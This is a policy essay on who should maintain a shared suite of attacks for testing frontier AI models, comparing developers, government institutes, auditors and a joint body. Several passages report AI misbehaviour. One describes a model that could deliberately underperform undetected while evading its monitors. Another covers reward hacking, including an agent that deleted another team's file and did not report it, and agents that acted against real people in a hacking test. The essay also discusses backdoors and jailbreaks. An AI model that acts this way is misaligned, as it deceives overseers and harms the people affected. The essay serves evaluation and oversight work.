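- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun important tests, ask whether they measure the right thing, or examine the argument that leads from the results to a claim of safety.
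- Robustness means testing the claim with different methods, which the assessor chooses. Adversarial testing belongs here.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, such as biologists who can help design a test for dangerous biological knowledge.

Robustness is the closest of these functions to the purpose of a shared attack suite. The Forum recommends giving attackers a list of known weaknesses, so that they don't waste time rediscovering them, and a model with realistic safeguards. It also concedes that safety training often changes a model's behaviour only superficially, leaving harmful abilities that attackers can still access.

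The developer still keeps most of the control. The Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. The developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how deep the work should go. The Forum says assessors should get only the information they need, with protection for training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It even allows the developer's own staff to do some of the robustness work if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams they are checking.

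The Forum is right that few organisations can do the work well, and a tester with poor security could leak a dangerous model. But an outsider who depends on the developer for timing, access and information cannot easily investigate something the developer would prefer to leave alone. The Forum left common standards, stable funding and rules for sharing findings for later.

### What rivals share with each other

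Companies can also check one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This could be very useful, since an attack that works on one company's model may well work on another's. But members can warn one another without telling the public, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement how many warnings the companies have exchanged or how quickly.

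That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so they wouldn't block the other's tests. Both published their findings on 27 August 2025.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with misuse.

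Both companies published some results that favoured a competitor, which makes the findings more believable than a company's praise for its own product. Each could also ask the other for a model with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers get. But the exercise covered only models already on sale, so neither company could have delayed the other's launch. Each also used its own tests on a rival's model that it knew less well than its own, and OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

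Commercial rivalry also limits such cooperation, which depends on two competitors staying on good terms and is therefore a weak foundation for a permanent suite. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's terms of service, although it said that access for safety testing would continue.

### What the companies choose to publish

Critics object that a company can choose which tests appear in its system card. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. That was probably sensible, but a company could use the same freedom to drop a test whose results had become embarrassing.

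The companies can reply that they do publish bad news. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could deliberately underperform in a test without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. That admission weakens OpenAI's own evidence for the model's safety, so the company had little selfish reason to make it. *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, by the testing company Promptfoo, found that an earlier OpenAI model was more permissive with sexual content, and OpenAI's own card reported the same. The card also reported that one model's jailbreak resistance score fell from 0.976 to 0.878.

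These examples show that system cards are more than advertising. But readers can't tell what a company left out, because they have no list of all the tests it ran. If companies registered their tests with an outside body before running them, they would find it harder to leave out bad results and could still keep the attacks private.

Critics also complain that each company uses its own protocol. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with those in its newest ones, because its tests, graders and policies keep changing. Companies have good reason to update their tests, since a test that never changed would soon be too easy, but they should run the new ones alongside a stable, shared test. OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Such a system would help companies agree on how serious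 a jailbreak is, but they could still use different methods to measure how often it works.

The hardest disagreement is over attacks that companies keep secret. A company that finds a powerful new attack can train its own model to resist it while its rivals' models stay vulnerable, which gives it a commercial reason not to disclose the attack. It also has a good safety reason, because publishing the attack could help criminals. OpenAI says it left details out of the public version of its Safeguards Report partly because attackers might use them, but outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial advantage mattered more.

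But safety is only a reason to keep attacks from the public, not from a custodian with good security. OpenAI has already shown selected outsiders the detailed biological threat scenarios that it won't publish. A company that wanted to protect people from an attack, including people who use its competitors' models, could give the attack to such a custodian and let it test every company's models with it.

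## The case for government institutes

A company with a dangerous new attack to share could reasonably give it to a government institute. Governments already guard secrets about weapons and cyberattacks, they don't sell AI models, and they can ask every company for the same access on the same terms.

Public bodies test other products this way. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares this with AI testing, where companies take part voluntarily. The highway agency can also buy a car from a dealer, while an institute that wants to attack a model before launch has to get it from the developer.

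### What a state can bring

Testing whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon requires knowing which steps have stopped people who tried. Much of that knowledge is secret, for good reason, so a university team working from published papers may test the model on steps that were never the obstacle. Intelligence agencies also see some foreign cyberattack techniques before security companies describe them publicly.

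UK AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators had "unique capability and expertise" for building national security information into their tests. The institute was arguing for its own importance, and outsiders can't check how much classified material goes into its tests or whether it changes the results. Still, few university groups could hold classified material at all.

A government can also keep a test private for a long time. UK AISI has its own question sets for chemistry and biology, which cover general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory technique. It first saw a model outperform biology PhD holders on the biology set in 2024, and reported in December 2025 that later models had far surpassed them. These sets contain exam questions rather than attacks, but a held-out set of attacks would need the same kind of protection.

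Readers would have reason to doubt a comparison of closed and open-weight models if it came from a company that sells closed models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, compared the hacking abilities of closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in 2026. It found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

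But governments have favourites too. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The US government would like American models to lead, so the UK's involvement adds some credibility to the finding.

Public money also comes in larger amounts than the grants that nonprofits depend on. UK AISI says it has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. But a large budget does not guarantee that maintenance is fully funded. In the autumn of 2025, UK AISI paid for only part of Arcadia Impact's budget for maintaining Inspect Evals, although the full budget would have taken about 0.5% of that £66 million.

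### A plan for government-led attacks

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that the US government pay for regular red team exercises against the AI companies. They worry that a foreign state or an insider could secretly tamper with a model during development. The model might then carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. They think tests that examine only a model's inputs and outputs are unlikely to find one.

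Proponents of government institutes cite Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 military exercise, as a precedent. A National Security Agency red team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses, and its findings led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

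The AI version would have two parts, because few people are good at both.

- Intelligence staff would try to break into a company's training data, computing clusters and development systems.
- Private security companies, such as Gray Swan, would start from the assumption that an attacker already had some access, and would try to corrupt a model.

The private teams would work on copies of the training setup, since damaging a real training run could waste millions of dollars. In the first rounds they would have full access and know all the defences. Later rounds would remove these advantages one at a time to find out how much protection a company needs before its staff can catch the attackers. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether a copy is realistic enough.

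One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the government could make the exercises compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or those it designates as critical infrastructure. No university has the power to do this. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, so developers have good reason to keep the government as a customer.

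The break-ins are the strongest part of the plan, because a private red team can't convincingly imitate a foreign intelligence service. The plan also shows that a government doesn't have to employ every attacker itself. It is less useful as a model for a shared attack suite, because the exercises would be occasional and the government would classify the results. Participating companies would receive only anonymised lessons, and the public would not learn which company had failed.

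### UK AISI

The British institute is the best working example of a government tester. Britain set it up in 2023 within a government department, and it now has more than 100 technical staff. Its director, Henry de Zoete, used to advise the prime minister on AI. It studies hacking, whether companies' safeguards prevent misuse, whether models behave as their developers intend, whether models could copy themselves or evade human control, and how models influence people.

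Much of this work is adversarial, and some of it involves inventing attacks, which poorly funded nonprofits struggle with most. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July it reported on its staff's attacks on the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale and with attracting leading technical staff for less than private-sector pay.

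UK AISI also gives away a good deal of software besides Inspect. Transect helps testers interpret what an AI agent did during a long task and check that interpretation against the transcript. Optstop saves computing time by stopping a test where the estimate is precise enough and continuing it where the result is still uncertain. In June 2026 UK AISI released a guide to its whole testing system, arranged in five layers, and suggested that other organisations use it to build "their own AISI". Other evaluators could therefore keep using much of the software if the institute closed.

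The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has voluntary relationships with AI companies that nobody else could easily take over. It has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. In October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a plan for better practice inside the companies. The plan's premise is that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and that the usual precautions have not kept up. The institute wants to work out technical practices with developers that could later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

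That modesty probably helps it stay on good terms with the companies, but it also means that a developer can ignore the advice, or stop sharing models, without breaking any law. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The second is the lack of statutory powers over access to models.

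In early December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He feared that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He may be right about the risk, but his answer weakens the claim that governments are free of commercial pressure, because it shows how badly Britain wants to buy frontier models even though it has none to sell.

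### CAISSI

The American institute, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. It has changed its name again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The government allocates it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

CAISSI's leadership has been unstable. The department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and CAISSI has had no permanent head since. The head of its parent institute is acting director.

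CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Publishing matters a great deal for a possible custodian because it lets other testers build on the work, as they could when the institute published its repairs to AgentDojo and its results with stronger attacks. Testing without publishing may help the government and the companies, but it doesn't help others who rely on the models.

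The most worrying part of the ABC News story has less evidence behind it. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of an altered finding, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

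Supporters of the change are more hopeful. The institute has $10 million, no director and little influence where it is, and they argue that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more of both. The company may want serious tests from its examiner, or it may prefer this examiner to a stricter one.

More money would help CAISI hire red teamers, but outsiders still could not tell whether the White House had edited a report, and they would have more reason to wonder. The supporters' argument would be much stronger if the institute were publishing again.

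### The White House request of September 2026

American companies routinely let UK AISI test models before release until Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and announced that only a set of US organisations could use it. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked the companies not to share these models with the British until US authorities had tested them.

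Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to be sure US systems were secure before partners got the models.

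A government might reasonably want a head start with a model that is good at finding software flaws, because such a model is a danger to anyone who hasn't fixed theirs yet. But it is hard to see how a few weeks of testing by a close ally would have added much to the danger, particularly when the companies were putting some of the models on sale anyway.

Politico said the White House made a request, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called it an order. The difference may not have meant much to the companies, since a company whose releases the government could restrict would think hard before refusing a request. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*, reported that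 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Access later resumed. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of that report, and neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented. The next day, Narayan confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that UK AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government.

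Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. It was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. In the same weeks, UK AISI was dealing with problems in its own testing. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had reported in August that AI agents had acted against real people during a hacking test, and that it had paused its riskiest hacking tests.

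UK AISI was able to continue some of its work on American models. It published its critical findings about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, during the dispute. Astra had been publicly available since 3 September, and Washington can't easily keep a foreign institute away from a product that anyone can use. But UK AISI lost the chance to find problems while a developer could still delay the launch.

If UK AISI had maintained the world's shared attack suite that September, it would have had the attacks, software and staff, but no early access to several of the most important models. The British law that the parliamentary committee wants would not have solved this. It could have made a company choose between sharing its model and selling in Britain, but if the US government had forbidden the company to share, it would probably have given up its British sales.

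An American custodian would have had access to the models. But other countries would then have depended on an institute that had stopped publishing its results and whose government had just decided that its allies could wait for access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri still think UK AISI could be an "honest broker" in technical work, because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. That is an advantage if American and Chinese companies are both to accept the results, but it is also why Britain has little influence over those companies.

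### The EU's legal powers and the international network

The European Union has gone further than Britain in law. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026.

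The Commission can use these investigative powers when a company's documents don't show whether it is obeying the Act, or to look into a serious risk across the Union, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. They don't give the AI Office the standing right a custodian would want to attack every new model before launch. But a company that refuses the office access has something to lose, and the EU is a much larger market to give up than Britain.

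The AI Office also hires outside experts. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, to provide technical help with testing. The subjects included weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Contractors can supply skills that a regulator lacks, but somebody has to check that they don't also depend on the AI companies for work.

Governments have also tried sharing the work. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before release. A wider group was founded that year as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada,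 the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

In July 2025 the network reported on a joint test of AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The members ran the test to improve their testing methods, not to rank models. A year later they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, which excludes red-team testing.

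So the network is useful for learning how to test, but it is a long way from running a common attack suite. The US and the UK both belong to it, and membership didn't protect Britain in September either. China is not a member, so the network would need another way to get early access to Chinese models.

### Which objections would outlast this US administration

It would be a mistake to reject public testing everywhere because one administration has handled it badly. These problems are not inherent in government testing. A different president could appoint a permanent director of CAISI, let it publish again, keep the White House out of its work and stop interfering with the British. UK AISI's output over the same period shows that a public institute can publish findings that embarrass a powerful company.

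The events of the past year could happen again. UK AISI is also part of a government department, and a future British government could cut its funding or block its reports. Any custodian has to be able to keep working when officials dislike its findings. A law that guaranteed an institute's budget and its right to publish would protect it better than the goodwill of whoever is in office.

Other objections apply to any national institute, whoever is in power. Its government can't guarantee it access to models made abroad. It also has to consider its country's economy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help British testing companies win business, which may be good policy but would give the institute a commercial interest it doesn't have now.

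The hardest objection is that intelligence agencies might want to keep the attacks for their own use. These agencies already collect software flaws, and the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the manufacturer or keep it for spying. An attack that hijacks AI agents would be just as tempting to keep if a foreign ministry used those agents. A government custodian would therefore need a firm rule that every attack goes promptly to the developers it affects, and foreign companies would have to believe that the rule applied to intelligence agencies too.

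## The case for independent auditors

A private auditing firm doesn't sell AI models and, unlike a government, has no intelligence agency that might want to keep an attack secret for its own use. If several developers trust the firm, it can see each one's confidential information and still tell the public how they compare. Accountants have long done this for company finances, with a few major failures, and supporters of AI auditing think it could work for models too.

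### Evaluators, commercial testers and auditors

People use the word "auditor" for organisations that do quite different work, and few of them keep a collection of attacks.

The research evaluators METR and Apollo Research have their own tests, but they mostly measure what a model can do, or tends to do, when nobody is trying to break it. These tests would therefore be a poor substitute for a collection of jailbreaks and prompt injections.

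Gray Swan and Irregular are security companies. Irregular sets hacking challenges in which the model is the attacker. Gray Swan attacks the models themselves, and of these four organisations it most clearly owns an attack suite.

An auditor in the stricter sense checks whether a company's claims about its own safety are true. That may involve attacks, but also reading internal documents and questioning staff. METR has recently come close to this at Anthropic, where six of its employees have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning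 threshold. A jailbreak test could not have produced that second finding, because it concerns the company's judgement about its own models.

### What an audit would cover

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to information that the public doesn't have. Auditing in this full sense did not exist when the proposal came out in January 2026.

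Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate test of one model can still mislead. Auditors might find the main product well defended but miss a less protected version built for one customer. A small change to a filter, or a newly connected tool, can make last month's result obsolete. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still help with it inside an agent that splits the job into harmless-looking steps.

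The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident arose long before any release. Outsiders who tested only the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, with an employee's access inside an AI company, but it still seems right about the incident.

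### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell which kind they are looking at. The costs below are rough estimates, and the last two dates were estimated assuming heavy investment soon after January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | When the proposal expected it to be possible |
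|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor studies one system. It runs its own private tests and does some red-teaming through an API, with a few privileges ordinary customers lack, such as switching off the safety filters. It reads the company's documents and largely believes them. An audit like this can expose an obvious flaw in the safeguards, but it can't reveal a model the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

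AAL-2 auditors rely mostly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, attack the model much more thoroughly, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they tested is the one customers get. They could catch a company that published only its flattering results, but might still miss deliberate deception.

Under AAL-3, the auditor stays for years and may examine anything, including the models' internals. It follows major training and release decisions as they happen, and its certificate lapses automatically when something important changes. Most concealment would fail under this scrutiny, although a company that was determined enough might tamper with the monitoring.

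AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company is cheating. Brundage and colleagues have in mind something like an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several independent teams would inspect buildings at short notice, test chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers, while red teams attacked the monitoring system. Governments would probably have to take part.

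The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. A shared attack suite would be most useful at those two levels. An auditor with three weeks doesn't have time to build a good suite, so it has to bring one, and somebody has to keep that suite up to date between audits.

### Keeping several companies' secrets

A developer that would not show an unreleased model to a rival might show it to a firm that audits both. Companies already let auditors examine their accounts and hired hackers test their networks. Brundage and colleagues also borrow an idea from company mergers, the "clean room", where a small team studies confidential material in isolation without passing it to colleagues who could exploit it.

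An auditor with several clients can see patterns across their models that no client can see alone. If one attack breaks four companies' models, the auditor can warn all four without telling any of them how the others' safeguards work. It can also run the same attacks on every model under the same conditions and publish the results in one format.

The auditor also has to keep its attacks secret from its clients. The proposal calls for test environments that the company can't observe, and for the company to promise not to keep the test material or train on it. Auditors could also plant canary data, distinctive text that would later reveal whether a model had trained on the tests. OpenMined has tested software for this kind of two-way secrecy with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that no customer was using.

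Publishing findings that readers can compare is harder. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the worry that an auditor shared by several companies might leak one client's ideas to another, and Anthropic evidently shares that worry. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

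Attack results should be easier to publish than the findings of whole-company audits. A company can let an auditor publish the share of prompt injections that succeeded against its model without revealing how it trained the model. This part of the case for auditors therefore looks stronger for adversarial testing.

### Why a company would hire an auditor

A hospital or a bank that wants to use a frontier model usually can't red-team it. When a trusted auditor has already done so, the customer saves the expense and has evidence to show a court if the model later causes harm. Insurers also need evidence before they can price the risk, and some have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. Governments could require audits for the AI they buy, especially for health and defence.

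Brundage and colleagues want nearly every frontier developer to be audited, partly because a bad accident at one company would damage public trust in the rest. They doubt that the market alone will achieve this, because some developers hardly sell to businesses and a company that pays for audits may fall behind one that skips them.

Some political pressure for outside audits came on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump announced that the heads of leading AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal risk reviews and outside audits. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead,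 project optimism and police yourselves."

On 3 December, the White House published the accord's first deadlines for its six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

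There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. The auditor would also start work up to a month before the company needed to have the standards that the auditor might check. The pledge is also loose about who qualifies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a promise to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and an evaluator might only run a few tests on one model.

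Still, six large companies have now named a date, including some besides the two that already publish the most about outside testing. That is at least a start on the broad participation Brundage and colleagues wanted.

### What the law requires

Illinois has gone further than the accord. Its law SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law with this requirement.

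A yearly audit is slow for this industry. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra within three months, so an annual report could easily describe models that most customers had stopped using. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the research group GovAI published in September, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

An audit also needs a standard to check the company against. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that existing laws contained few substantive standards and mostly required companies to have some kind of safety policy. If auditors in Illinois mainly check whether a company followed its own policy, a company with a weak policy could pass easily. Requiring an audit also doesn't by itself give auditors a common set of attacks, so two auditors could test similar models and get results that can't be compared.

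The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals more directly with testing. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test models that could pose risks across society, and the code sets terms for the evaluators' access. Brundage and colleagues judge that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

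The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code also doesn't specify which attacks evaluators should use or who should maintain those attacks.

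### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and publish the results. The tracker shows what a commercial tester can do without waiting for a law.

The best-known result concerns reward hacking, in which an agent cheats at its task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

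OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so a customer would learn little from the developer's name alone.

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios. Smaller gaps deserve more caution because the headline figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Two such scenarios would add 8 percentage points, which is more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

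The tracker's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse are closer to what a shared attack suite would contain than tests of reward hacking, where nobody is trying to make the agent cheat. Gray Swan ran jailbreaks against 54 models and reported the chance that a single attempt would succeed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that chance was 1.4% on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Single-attempt rates are more useful for comparing models than for judging whether any of them is safe.

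University projects have struggled to pay for a steady supply of new attacks. Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions, for which it has paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made about 5.7 million attempts. Of these, 157,308 succeeded, and they came from only 1,179 contestants.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Anyone may reuse the published charts and the data behind them, and may report an error. But an outsider who doubts that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its runs can't rerun the scenarios, and only Gray Swan and the people it chooses to trust can check the scoring. In the file store scenario, for example, a reader would want to know whether the agent could tell that another team needed the file.

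Gray Swan also works for companies that it ranks. OpenAI and Anthropic publish its prompt-injection results in their system cards, and their models took the top seven places for reward hacking. Both companies put a lot of effort into this problem and their models may simply be better, so the ranking isn't evidence of favouritism, but a sceptical rival would want to check it. The tracker also has results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan seems to be testing something that it helped make. It has published an independence policy, but seeing some of the scenarios would do more to help readers judge whether a score is right.

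### Too few auditors, and nobody to check them

There may not be enough good auditors to meet the demand. The accord's six signatories each had four weeks from the publication of the deadlines to hire an auditor. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes widespread questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

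Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a lead auditor hire specialists, so that one firm doesn't need its own experts on biology, cybersecurity and corporate governance. They also suggest training university researchers to do some of the work. Small firms may turn down the riskiest models for fear that a developer will sue them over a bad report, so Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

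Large firms can grow faster. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. That is far more money than Inspect Evals has, and it could pay for engineers, but skilled attackers are scarce, and some of the new auditors may come from the small group of people who already do this work elsewhere.

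Customers also can't easily tell a good auditor from a bad one. AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors, but the scheme to accredit them was only a recommendation in the proposal. It would start with basic competence in AI systems, auditing and ethics, and add certificates for specialities such as biosecurity. As late as September, Anthropic wrote that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

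AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, sets terms for disclosing who did the testing, their access and their conflicts of interest. METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce are early adopters. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. Some signatories run organisations that would get the work, but readers would still learn more from two auditors who disagree in public than from either alone.

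For enforcement, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The AI version would be a nonprofit that inspects audits and can revoke an audit firm's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. This would keep testing in private hands, where Brundage and colleagues expect more expertise and less concentration of power, and give governments the final say on the rules. The oversight body would take years to set up if it needed new laws, and the companies' auditors are due to start work this winter.

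The objection to private attack suites is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their methods in enough detail that another auditor with the same access could reproduce the main steps, but they exempt evaluation techniques that are unique to the auditor. A private attack suite would fall under that exemption, so an auditor could follow the rule and still publish success rates that no other auditor could check.

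Under the proposal, an auditor can register its questions, measures and pass marks before it sees any results, which makes it harder to adjust the test to suit a client. An oversight body can also have a second auditor repeat an audit. For an attack suite, the second auditor would receive the private attacks, run them on the same models and rescore a sample of the replies. Somebody other than the attacks' owner would then have checked the scores. The attacks would stay secret from developers, although a second organisation would be able to leak them.

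Even a test suite with reliable scores can be acquired, as Promptfoo was. Outsiders could keep Promptfoo's code because it was open, but they have no copy of Gray Swan's private tests. If a frontier developer bought Gray Swan, the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would disqualify it as an independent evaluator, but they wouldn't give outsiders its tests.

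## The case for a joint body with divided duties

A joint body would divide a custodian's duties among several organisations, under written rules about who decides what, because each existing candidate is good at some of those duties and badly placed for others. Much of the argument for this arrangement is that losing one organisation would matter less. If an AI developer bought Gray Swan, for example, another organisation would still hold a copy of the private tests and have the right to keep using them.

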